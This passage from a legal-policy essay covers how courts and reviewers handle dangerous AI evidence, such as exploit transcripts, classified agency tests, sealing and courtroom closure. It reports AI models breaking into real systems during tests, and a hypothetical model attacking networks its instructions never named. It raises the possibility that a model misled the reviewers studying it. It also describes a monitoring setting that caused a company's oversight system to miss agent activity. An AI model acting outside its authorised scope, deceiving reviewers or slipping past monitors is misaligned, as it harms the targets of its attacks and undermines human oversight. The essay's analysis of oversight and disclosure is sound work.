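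The reviewers also checked whether the set was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. The hospital's expert could do something similar by picking test runs at random from the developer's computing bills and asking for the transcript of each.

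Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the reviewers had AI agents read them. In six days, the agents used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, half of what the Times said it needed for its queries. The agents made errors that the reviewers did not catch for some time. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the reviewers. A court's expert should use a model from a different company, or at least one that is not under investigation.

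The reviewers could not question the main model in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible safety measure, but it kept the reviewers from testing their explanations of the model's behavior. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

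OpenAI could also redact nonpublic information from the published report. It limited the reviewers to thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private report, and they paraphrased some of the others. Unlike an expert appointed by a judge, METR depends on being invited back, and it acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders had influenced its decisions during drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions.

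Preparing for an outside review can turn up evidence that a developer's own search missed, so a developer can honestly swear that it has produced everything and still be wrong. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models got into real computer systems during tests, and had announced three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth case there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

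In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, the possibility that they would pursue aims their developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report, which included examples withheld from the public. These examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but made no redactions.

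METR had far more access for two reviews it published in November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

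The deeper review was therefore harder for outsiders to check. This trade-off may be common, although two cases are too few to establish a pattern. A court can partly avoid the problem because lawyers with access under the protective order can question the expert about the hidden evidence.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers continuously host outside evaluators and give them much the same access as employees. The paper argues that this can be safer than remote testing, because the company does not have to send login details over the internet and can require evaluators to use company devices. It can also reveal problems that are invisible from outside. In a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, a METR evaluator found that changing a single setting could cause the company's monitoring system to misclassify its AI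 agents' activity and probably miss it. The paper quotes METR's view that this was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

Several safeguards used in other industries would suit a lawsuit. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices and can read a bank's systems but not change them. Research centers that hold sensitive health data check what visitors want to take out. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before they can accept paid work from a bank they have supervised. A judge could similarly make an expert wait before working for the developer's competitor.

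The hospital might also try to get the reviewers' own records. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. An outside evaluator who kept notes on the developer's hacking tests might have weaker security than the developer and less money to fight such a demand. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluator agree in advance to notify the developer of any demand, where the law permits, and to seek a protective order. Keeping the most dangerous notes in the developer's building would be safer still, because a thief who broke into the evaluator's office would not find them.

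### Reading rooms for chemical accidents

The United States has also let the general public read sensitive documents under supervision. Under the Clean Air Act, thousands of plants that handle dangerous chemicals had to describe how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach in a worst-case accident. The Environmental Protection Agency planned to put these scenarios online. The FBI and others warned that terrorists could use them to choose targets, and in August 1999 Congress restricted their release.

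Rules issued a year later required at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Anyone with government-issued photo identification can sign in and read the scenarios on paper, without giving a reason. Visitors may take notes but cannot remove or photocopy the pages. Each person can see the scenarios for up to ten plants a month anywhere in the country, plus any number of plants that could affect the area where they live or work. People who only want to know whether an accident could reach their address can ask the agency without visiting a room.

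The monthly limit does little to protect any one plant, because a single visit is enough to read about it. But the limit slows down anyone compiling a national list of the worst targets. One person covering ten plants a month would need 125 years to get through all of the country's approximately 15,000, although a group could divide the work or concentrate on the most likely candidates.

A room like this might suit a long catalogue of AI test results, if each entry were fairly harmless and the danger came from comparing them all. A state could let residents read the results for a few models at a time. The room would not suit the transcript in the hospital's case, because the first visitor could memorize the crucial command in one visit.

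## Using classified-evidence procedures

Courts have special procedures for handling government secrets, but a document is not a government secret just because it is dangerous. In the hospital's case, a transcript containing an exploit that still works would not be enough for the developer to invoke these procedures. They become relevant when a government agency has tested the model, or when officials restrict a model and will not give their full reasons in public.

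### When the government can classify a company's findings

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the main US rules on classification. Its text appears in the White House's *21st Century Government*. Before classifying information, an authorized official must decide that its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. The information must fall into at least one of eight categories, which include cryptology, weapons of mass destruction and weaknesses in infrastructure. It must also be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it.

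The requirement of government ownership or control keeps most of what a private developer learns from being classified. If the developer tests its model with its own staff and money, officials generally cannot classify the results, even if the results describe a flaw in every bank's computers. This changes if an agency pays for the test, because the developer is then producing the results for the government. A government contractor that produces information it thinks needs classifying must protect it and send it to the right agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

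The rules are less clear when a developer voluntarily sends its test report to an agency. Officials can classify their own analysis of the report, and perhaps the agency's copy, but that doesn't necessarily mean the developer must restrict access to the original. However, an employee who signs a secrecy agreement to work with the agency may have to keep quiet about what officials say, and could have trouble separating it from what the company already knew.

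The order bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. They also cannot classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. But they can classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new and damaging, so an agency could keep secret a table that combined its results for many models.

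Nuclear weapons data is the main exception to the ownership rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "restricted data", which is secret from the moment it exists, whoever creates it. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights of a freely downloadable model might themselves be "born secret" if the public could retrieve weapons data from them. If a model runs behind the developer's filters, perhaps only its outputs would be born secret. They think a developer would probably be liable for such an output even if the model had assembled it from public sources.

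That is a prediction about how an old statute would apply, and a court might disagree. The penalties also require intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Still, a developer whose model produced what looked like an unpublished weapon design should call the Department of Energy before showing the transcript to its own outside lawyers, let alone to an opponent. An ordinary protective order would not make that disclosure lawful.

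The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the government bar inventors from disclosing inventions they own outright, if they have applied for a patent and disclosure could be "detrimental to national security". The Federation of American Scientists counted 5,321 secrecy orders in effect in the early 2010s. In 1978, at the urging of the National Security Agency (NSA), officials imposed one on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but they withdrew it after a public outcry. The act would rarely apply to evidence of AI capabilities, because it depends on someone applying for a patent, and a developer has little reason to patent an exploit.

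### *United States v. Progressive*

The best-known attempt to enforce the "born secret" rule began in 1979, when the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article by Howard Morland. Morland, a freelance writer with no access to classified files, had interviewed scientists and government employees and worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb.

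The government's lawyers conceded that much of the information was public but argued, Zhang and Henderson recount, that the danger lay in ideas "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. Courts very rarely forbid publication in advance, but Warren did so in March 1979 because he feared that a mistake in the magazine's favor "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

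The secret became public before the case ended. A researcher working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government had declassified it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, held a hydrogen bomb design contest, which the first entrant whose design the Department of Energy classified would win. Hansen then described the bomb's workings in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on September 16, and the government dropped its case the next day because it no longer had a secret to protect. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November.

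An appeals court had heard the case but had not ruled, so nobody knows whether the "born secret" rule would survive a constitutional challenge. The injunction delayed publication by about six months, but the publicity may have sped up disclosure by making amateurs like Hansen aware that anyone could work out the answer from library materials. An order against one AI developer would have the same weakness if a rival's model could find the same thing, as Google's did with the firmware flaw that Anthropic's model found.

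### CIPA in an invented prosecution

The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) of 1980 governs the use of classified information in federal criminal trials. Congress passed it largely to stop "graymail", in which a defendant, often a former official, threatened to reveal secrets in court unless prosecutors dropped the case. CIPA covers information the government has classified and restricted nuclear data, but not a private developer's ordinary test records.

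Suppose one of the hospital's attackers admits using the model to break into an accounting firm, but says the model then attacked the hospital by itself. Prosecutors charge him with both break-ins and with intentionally damaging the hospital's computers, so his account could matter a great deal. A federal agency has tested the same model, perhaps for the classified benchmark the government developed under Executive Order 14409. In nine of 60 tests, the model attacked a network its instructions had not mentioned. The agency's report is secret because it also describes hacking tools the agency uses.

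The defense may have trouble learning that the report exists. If the agency took no part in the investigation, prosecutors may say they had no duty to search its files. In this example, they did search, found the report and told the judge.

The judge first issues a protective order, which CIPA requires if the government asks for one. The defendant's lawyer typically has to pass a background check and read the secret documents in a guarded room. The defendant is often not allowed to see them, so his lawyer can read about the nine tests but cannot ask him whether the model behaved the same way on the night of the attack.

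Prosecutors can next ask the judge to let them remove secrets from what they give the defense, and they may make this request in private. They can cut passages, summarize them, or admit the facts the passages would tend to prove. In *United States v. Yunis* (1989), a federal appeals court held that the defense is entitled to classified information only if it is helpful as well as relevant. The nine tests would meet that standard, but the hacking tools probably would not.

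A judge who hasn't heard about the accounting firm could easily and wrongly conclude that the nine tests showed only a badly behaved model and had no bearing on what the defendant intended. Many judges therefore let defense lawyers explain their theory in private too, without the prosecutors present.

The defense must give written notice of any classified information it expects to reveal. If the judge sets no deadline, the notice is due at least 30 days before trial. The judge can exclude any classified information the notice omits. The notice prevents a surprise in front of the jury, but it also reveals the defense's strategy to prosecutors. CIPA partly offsets this by generally requiring prosecutors to disclose what they will use to rebut the information.

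The judge then holds a hearing on whether the defense may use each item. The hearing is private if the Attorney General certifies that a public one could reveal secrets. The ordinary rules of evidence are supposed to apply, although some courts also weigh the government's interest in secrecy. If the judge finds the nine tests admissible, prosecutors can propose a substitute for the report. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense".

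A summary saying "In nine of 60 government tests, this model attacked a computer network that its instructions had not named" would probably be enough. "The model occasionally exceeded its instructions" would not be, because a juror could take that to mean it had opened the wrong file. The defense might also reasonably want to know whether the agency had told the model to pursue any target it liked. If the agency had done so in all nine tests, the first statement would be misleading, and prosecutors would be right to object to it too.

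If no substitute is good enough, the Attorney General can refuse to allow disclosure. The judge must then forbid the defendant to reveal the information, and would normally dismiss the charges. If dismissal would not serve justice, CIPA allows lighter sanctions. The judge could dismiss only the charges about the hospital, bar a government witness from testifying, or decide a disputed fact against the government. In this case, the judge might tell the jury to accept that the model could choose new targets by itself. The government can appeal before any sanction takes effect.

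Prosecutors therefore bear the consequences of keeping the secret, which is fair because they chose to bring the case. CIPA also doesn't let them convict a defendant with evidence withheld from him. In *United States v. Abu Ali* (2008), prosecutors gave the jury complete copies of classified documents after giving the defendant only redacted versions. A federal appeals court held that this violated his right to confront the evidence, but upheld the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming.

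The defendant might do better with the developer's own records. If the company ran similar tests, its results would not be classified, and he could show them to the jury without any of these steps. To get them, he would first have to meet the demanding test for subpoenas in criminal cases.

### The state secrets privilege in civil cases

The hospital cannot use CIPA in its negligence suit because CIPA applies only to criminal cases. If the hospital asks for the agency's report to prove that officials had warned the developer, the government can claim the state secrets privilege. The head of the department must make the claim formally, after personally considering the matter. The judge then applies the "reasonable danger" test from *Reynolds*, a dispute over a crash report. If the claim succeeds, nobody can use the agency's report.

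The lawsuit can then go one of three ways:

- It continues without the report. The hospital might prove the warning with an unclassified email from the developer's safety team.
- It ends because one side cannot make its case. The hospital loses if the report was its only proof. If the developer needed the report for a valid defense, the judge may also have to rule for the developer.
- It ends because any trial would risk exposing the secret, even if both sides have other evidence.

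In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men who said the CIA had flown them abroad to be tortured sued a private company that had allegedly helped plan the flights. The government joined the case and claimed the state secrets privilege, so the company did not have to claim any privilege itself. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit by six votes to five because continuing it risked exposing state secrets. An AI developer that had worked closely with an intelligence agency could have a lawsuit against it dismissed in the same way.

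Sometimes secrecy prevents a court from deciding for either side. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), two contractors said they had failed to build a stealth aircraft because the Navy withheld what it knew about stealth technology. The courts could not examine that defense without exposing secrets. The Supreme Court left both sides where they had been on the day the contractors sued, so neither could get money from the other. The result was imperfect, but the government did not win simply by refusing to produce the evidence.

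The privilege can also cover technical records held by private parties. In *Crater Corp. v. Lucent Technologies* (2005), the government used it to block discovery about an underwater fiber-optic connector in a lawsuit between two companies. An appeals court revived part of the case because the trial judge had dismissed it before determining what the plaintiff could prove without the secrets. Lucent had been working for the government, so the decision does not settle whether officials could claim the privilege over a test that an AI developer ran entirely for its own purposes.

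To decide whether the privilege applies, judges often read a secret statement from the government ex parte, meaning without the other side. US courts usually refuse to decide the lawsuit itself on evidence that only one side has seen, but Congress has allowed this for some national-security decisions. For example, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the government give classified evidence to a reviewing court in private. Even then, the company challenging the decision may be entitled to see the unclassified evidence, as a federal appeals court held in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) for a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon.

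### TikTok, Anthropic and the June 2026 directive

In the TikTok case, judges avoided secret evidence when they could. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. When TikTok challenged the law, the government filed classified evidence that the company and its lawyers were not allowed to read. An appeals court upheld the law without relying on that evidence. The Supreme Court also upheld it in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), basing its decision on the public record. Justice Gorsuch welcomed this, writing that efforts to use secret evidence in court "present obvious constitutional concerns".

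Anthropic's suits over its designation as a supply-chain risk also involved a claim about national security. In early 2026 the company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. After talks broke down, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in a California trial court and in a federal appeals court.

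In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) describes a record that included emails between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, but does not mention secret evidence. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it proper notice. She also noted that officials were discussing new uses for the company's Mythos model, which did not fit with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

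The appeals court, however, upheld a parallel designation under a different law on September 25, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. That reasoning does not obviously depend on secrets, since any developer can change its own models. It is unclear whether the judges also saw classified evidence.

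The government gave even less explanation when it restricted two Anthropic models in June. Export controls limit what Americans can send or show to foreigners, and they can apply to unclassified information. On June 12, three days after Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a separate suit over public records, says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic shut off both models for all users.

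The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Anthropic said officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, which it considered a narrow problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. If so, the company had to comply before it could check whether the danger was real.

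Legion LegalTech, which had built its legal software around Fable 5, sued on June 23. Its developers in Canada could no longer use the model. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to cancel the directive and called the harm to its business "existential". According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the export-control laws and that no existing export category covered access to a model running on Anthropic's servers.

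Legion had reason to frame its case this way because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of whether an agency acted reasonably. A challenger generally has to show that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, and a judge can often decide that without reading intelligence reports. The government lifted the controls on June 30, a week after Legion sued, which removed much of the reason for the suit. There is no sign that the case had reached the point where classified evidence would matter.

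The directive could have disrupted other lawsuits. During those 18 days, a Canadian expert could not have tested either model for the hospital without a license, even in the developer's inspection room. A judge who expects a long case should therefore have a second expert ready to take over if the rules change.

### Britain's closed material procedure

British courts can decide some civil cases partly on evidence that one side never sees, using a closed material procedure. In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that judges could not adopt such a procedure in an ordinary damages claim without Parliament's permission. Parliament gave that permission in the Justice and Security Act 2013. A judge can now allow the procedure if a party would otherwise have to disclose something that would damage national security, and if the procedure would serve the fair and effective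 administration of justice. The procedure is not available in criminal trials.

The excluded side gets a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who argues for its interests in the closed hearings but does not take instructions from it in the usual way. The two can talk freely until the advocate reads the secret material. After that, the advocate generally needs the court's permission to communicate with the excluded side about the case. If the judge decides the government should disclose an item and the government refuses, the judge can stop it from relying on the item or require it to concede a point.

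Suppose the hospital is in London, and a British agency warned the developer before release that the model could break into remote-access software. In the United States, a successful privilege claim would remove the warning from the case. In Britain, the judge could read the warning and rule for the hospital because of it. But the developer would already know what the warning said, and the hospital would have to prove its case while knowing less than the developer or the judge about the most important document.

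The table compares the main procedures.

| Procedure | Who can see the secret evidence | Can someone win with evidence the other side hasn't seen? | Who usually pays for the secrecy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIPA, in US criminal trials | The judge, prosecutors and often the defendant's cleared lawyer | Prosecutors cannot | Prosecutors |
| State secrets privilege, in US civil cases | The government and sometimes the judge | No, because nobody can use it | Whoever needed the evidence |
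| Private review of some US national-security decisions | The judge and the government | Yes, if a statute allows it | The challenger |
| Closed material procedure, in British civil cases | The judge, the government and the special advocate | Yes | The excluded side, unless the evidence helps it |

Critics object to letting one side win with secret evidence because the other side often knows something that would explain or disprove it. In the US case *Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee v. McGrath* (1951), Justice Frankfurter wrote that fairness "can rarely be obtained by secret, one-sided determination of facts". When ministers proposed the British law, most of the special advocates objected that closed procedures were "inherently unfair". They have also complained that in practice they can rarely call their own expert witnesses.

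That complaint is especially serious for evidence about AI. The hospital's engineers might see at once that the agency had tested a version of the remote-access software the hospital never used. A special advocate reading the same page might not notice, and would not be allowed to ask the engineers.

Defenders of closed procedures reply that the alternative may be no trial at all. A claimant whose case depends on a state secret will often lose in an American court without any judge considering whether the claim is true. A government may also be unable to defend itself. Before *Al Rawi* reached the Supreme Court, Britain had settled with the former Guantánamo detainees who brought the case, and ministers argued that they could not defend such claims in open court. A closed hearing at least lets a judge decide the case on all the evidence.

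This is a good answer when the only alternative is dismissal, but not when a summary would do. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), Britain's highest court held that people under control orders, which severely restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their special advocates. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to extend that guarantee to an employment case. The London hospital might therefore receive only a vague outline, but the judge could insist on more. Giving the special advocate a cleared expert on AI testing would also answer much of the objection, and would probably cost little compared with the rest of the lawsuit.

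### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In late 2026, AI companies made discoveries that tested how far the US government could control private research. On December 2, the NSA urged the operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that AI companies had told the government of discoveries affecting some encryption now in use.

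Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave more detail in a joint statement three days later. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not reveal their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They had also consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

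News reports mention a pause in research that the joint statement does not. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to stop this work, partly for fear that China would steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them had done so. In a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two unnamed sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request, and one said that Anthropic had done so in October.

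According to the same sources, the NSA was considering a rule that would give it a first look at significant code-breaking results. It might also require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work. Reuters could not establish whether the agency meant these as formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. The security expert Christopher Soghoian predicted that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

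Executive Order 13526 would not easily support a general ban. Cryptology is one of its categories, and a way to break widely used encryption clearly relates to national security. But if a company made the discovery with its own researchers and computers, the government neither owned nor commissioned the result. The NSA's proposals might get around this problem. An agency that took a first look at the result could write its own analysis and classify that. A researcher who accepted a clearance would normally have to sign an agreement to protect classified information. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers feared that officials would classify the cryptographers' own work and bar them from reading it.

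The NSA has tried a voluntary approach before. After the dispute over Davida's device, a panel of academics and officials recommended in 1981 that researchers send the NSA their cryptography papers before publication, though they could ignore the agency's advice. Compulsory limits were less successful. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held that requiring a license to publish encryption code violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

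A voluntary pause also leaves it unclear who could see the existing records. Suppose a bank's customers lost money to someone who had found the same weakness, and sued an AI company for not warning the bank. If the company's notes were unclassified, they would be open to discovery like any other business records, though the company could ask for a strict protective order. If the government claimed the state secrets privilege, the customers might never learn when the company found the weakness, one of the facts both companies have declined to publish.

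## Keeping hazardous details out of the public court record

The public has no right to read the exploit transcript while the hospital's lawyers are still preparing their case. The parties to a federal lawsuit exchange discovery material privately, and Rule 5(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure generally bars them from filing it with the court until they use it in the case. That protection ends when a lawyer attaches the transcript to a motion or shows it to a jury. It then becomes part of the record the court uses to decide the case, and a reporter, a rival company or a criminal can ask to see it.

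A protective order will not keep hazardous details secret once they are filed in court. Judge Jon Tigar's *Standing Order Governing Administrative Motions to File Materials Under Seal* (Northern District of California, 2026) does not let lawyers justify sealing a document just by citing a protective order that allowed them to label it confidential. Vague references to "competitive harm" almost always fail too.

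A lawyer can keep many hazardous details out of the public record by filing less. For example, a hospital trying to prove when a developer ran a test may need to file only the page that shows the date. The judge then doesn't have to decide whether to seal the other pages.

### The tests for sealing a filing

The public has two rights of access. The older one comes from the common law, the rules judges have developed case by case. In *Nixon v. Warner Communications* (1978), the Supreme Court recognized a general right to inspect and copy court records, but left judges considerable discretion to refuse. The second right comes from the First Amendment and is harder to overcome. Under *Press-Enterprise Co. v. Superior Court* (1986), it applies if courts have traditionally held that kind of proceeding in public and openness helps the proceeding work. It covers criminal trials, and several appeals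 courts have extended it to civil trials and some civil filings, although the Supreme Court has not ruled on that.

*Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006) sets the test for sealing records in federal courts in the western states, including California, where several leading AI developers are based. Kenneth Kamakana, a Honolulu police officer, said his department had transferred him out of its intelligence unit for reporting other officers' misconduct. The two sides agreed to seal records and later settled. A newspaper asked for the sealed records. *Public access right trumps parties' secrecy agreement*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reports that the city and the US Justice Department failed to persuade an appeals court that their interest in secrecy outweighed the public's right of access.

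Under *Kamakana*, anyone who wants to seal papers attached to a motion about the merits of a case must show "compelling reasons". Good cause is enough if the motion is only loosely connected with the merits, as most discovery motions are. So a judge could more easily seal the transcript if the hospital filed it with a motion to get more documents than with a motion to win the case without a trial.

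Under *Kamakana*, as quoted in a ruling reproduced by CounselStack, preventing the release of trade secrets can be a compelling reason to seal court records, but sparing a company embarrassment or further lawsuits is not enough by itself. Danger to other hospitals is not among the examples, though a judge could easily treat it as at least as serious as the loss of a trade secret. The developer may have more trouble with the rule, quoted in the Northern District of California's *Synchronoss Technologies v. Dropbox Inc* (2019), that a judge must give a factual basis for sealing "without relying on hypothesis or conjecture", because any prediction about what criminals will do is partly conjecture. A neutral expert's finding that the commands still work on software in use would give the judge a much firmer basis.

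In New York, the main case is *Lugosch v. Pyramid Co. of Onondaga* (2006), in which business partners accused their company and its founder of defrauding them. Newspapers wanted to read the sealed papers both sides had filed on whether to end the case before trial. According to RCFP's *Court ordered to review sealed records request*, the appeals court held that only "specific, on-the-record findings" could justify keeping the papers secret, and that any sealing had to be narrow.

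The Second Circuit has since held that papers attached to a motion remain judicial documents, which the public can ask to see, even if the hospital and the developer settle before the judge rules on the motion. The public's claim does not become trivial just because the judge never relied on the papers. Papers that argue for sealing are judicial documents too, so a developer that must explain exactly why a page is dangerous has to do so in a document the public can ask to see.

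The developer can file two explanations, one public and one sealed. In the public one, it would say that 14 pages contain commands for breaking into software that hospitals use, that a neutral expert has confirmed the commands work, and that the danger should fall by June. In the sealed one, it would name the software and explain the commands. The judge could then make a specific public finding without describing the flaw.

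Courts cannot avoid reviewing documents individually by sealing everything of a certain type. Hawaii's court rules required people to file all medical and health records under seal, without a judge reviewing each one. Paez (2024) wrote for a federal appeals panel in *Civil Beat Law Center v. Maile* that this was unconstitutionally broad. A rule that automatically sealed all evidence of dangerous AI capabilities would probably fail for the same reason, since it would cover test scores that could be released without hurting anyone.

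### Closing a courtroom

At trial, the judge may have to ask spectators to leave while a witness explains an exploit. In a criminal case, the defendant has a Sixth Amendment right to a public trial, and the public has its own right under the First Amendment. An agreement between the prosecution and the defendant is therefore not enough to close the courtroom.

*Waller v. Georgia* (1984) sets the usual test for closing a hearing over the defendant's objection. As quoted by FindLaw, the test requires whoever wants the closure to identify an overriding interest that openness would probably harm. The closure must be no broader than that interest requires, and the judge must consider reasonable alternatives and make findings that support the decision. The Court acknowledged that openness can give way to "the government's interest in inhibiting disclosure of sensitive information". Such information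 could plausibly include a working exploit.

The police in *Waller* had tapped telephones, and the trial judge closed the entire hearing on whether prosecutors could use the evidence. The hearing lasted seven days, but the lawyers played tapes for less than two and a half hours, according to the summary on Justia. Few of the tapes mentioned anyone outside the case. The Supreme Court ordered a new, public hearing.

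In the first *Press-Enterprise* decision, also from 1984, the Supreme Court rejected an even broader closure by a California judge, who had shut the public out of all but three days of a six-week jury selection. *When May a Trial Be Closed?*, a chapter in the legal database vLex, recounts the case and notes that courts have approved closures to protect national security. Courts disagree about whether making spectators sign in and show identification counts as a closure. A sign-in sheet might help investigators trace a leak, though it would not prevent one.

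A judge who excludes everyone for the entire hearing must meet the full *Waller* test. Several appeals courts accept a somewhat weaker justification for a partial closure, such as excluding some spectators or clearing the room briefly. In the hospital's case, closing the courtroom for two hours of testimony about the commands would be much easier to defend than closing it for two weeks of testimony about everything the developer knew. The court could release a redacted transcript that evening, so the public could still read most of the testimony even though they couldn't watch it.

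### Showing the jury what spectators cannot see

The judge can often keep the courtroom open to the public. The simplest way is to give copies of the exhibit to the witness, lawyers and jurors but not to spectators. The expert might say, "The command on line 12 gave the model control of the server", and let the jurors read line 12. The court collects the copies each day. Spectators can follow the argument but can't judge whether line 12 does what the expert says.

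Lawyers who have to mention a secret detail many times can replace it with a code name. Each juror gets a card showing that "Component A" means a particular part of the remote-access software. This works for a few names, but with 30, the witness will eventually say a real one aloud. Cross-examination also becomes clumsy, because a lawyer has to check whether the card covers an unexpected question before asking it.

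Both methods can hurt a defendant. Jurors who handle a numbered copy under guard may take it as proof that its contents are dangerous, even if the defense says the exploit never worked. The judge should tell them to draw no conclusion from the precautions. In *United States v. Rosen* (2007), prosecutors wanted to use codes and restricted exhibits for much of the trial of two lobbyists accused of conspiring to pass on defense secrets. Judge T.S. Ellis refused, ruling that such extensive use amounted to closing the trial, though he later allowed a more limited version.

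Parties usually file written evidence in two versions, a full one under seal and a redacted one for the public. Under the District of Minnesota's *LR 5.6*, a party that files a document under temporary seal with a motion must file the public version at the same time. Some courts are stricter, so lawyers have to check the local rule. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of California's *Procedures for Filing Redacted or Sealed Confidential or Highly Sensitive Documents* (2022) bar even redacted filings without a court order.

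The judge can also split the decision into a public judgment with the reasoning and a sealed annex with the method. The judge should be able to explain the result without relying on anything that appears only in the annex. Otherwise, the next hospital to sue cannot tell what the court decided, and people outside the case cannot tell whether the decision was right.

In *Company Doe v. Public Citizen* (2014), a federal appeals court reviewed a much more extreme example of secrecy. A manufacturer had sued to keep a report linking its product to an infant's death out of a government safety database. The trial judge let the company use a false name, sealed the case file and published an opinion with large parts blacked out. Consumer groups appealed, and the appeals court ordered the record unsealed. The company had feared for its reputation, which is a far weaker reason for secrecy than preventing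 an attack. However, an AI developer might ask for similar secrecy by claiming that even its name would attract criminals.

### Rewriting an expert's paragraph

Suppose the hospital's expert writes this about an invented program called WardLink:

> On February 11, the developer's engineers had the release version of the model attack WardLink 8.2, the remote-access software the hospital used. The model found that the login page mishandles very long session names. It wrote a 40-line program that sends one and took control of the server in 47 minutes without a password. The model succeeded in eight of ten such tests. I ran the program five times on an isolated copy of WardLink, and it worked every time. The developer's safety team received the results on March 3.

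The public version could read:

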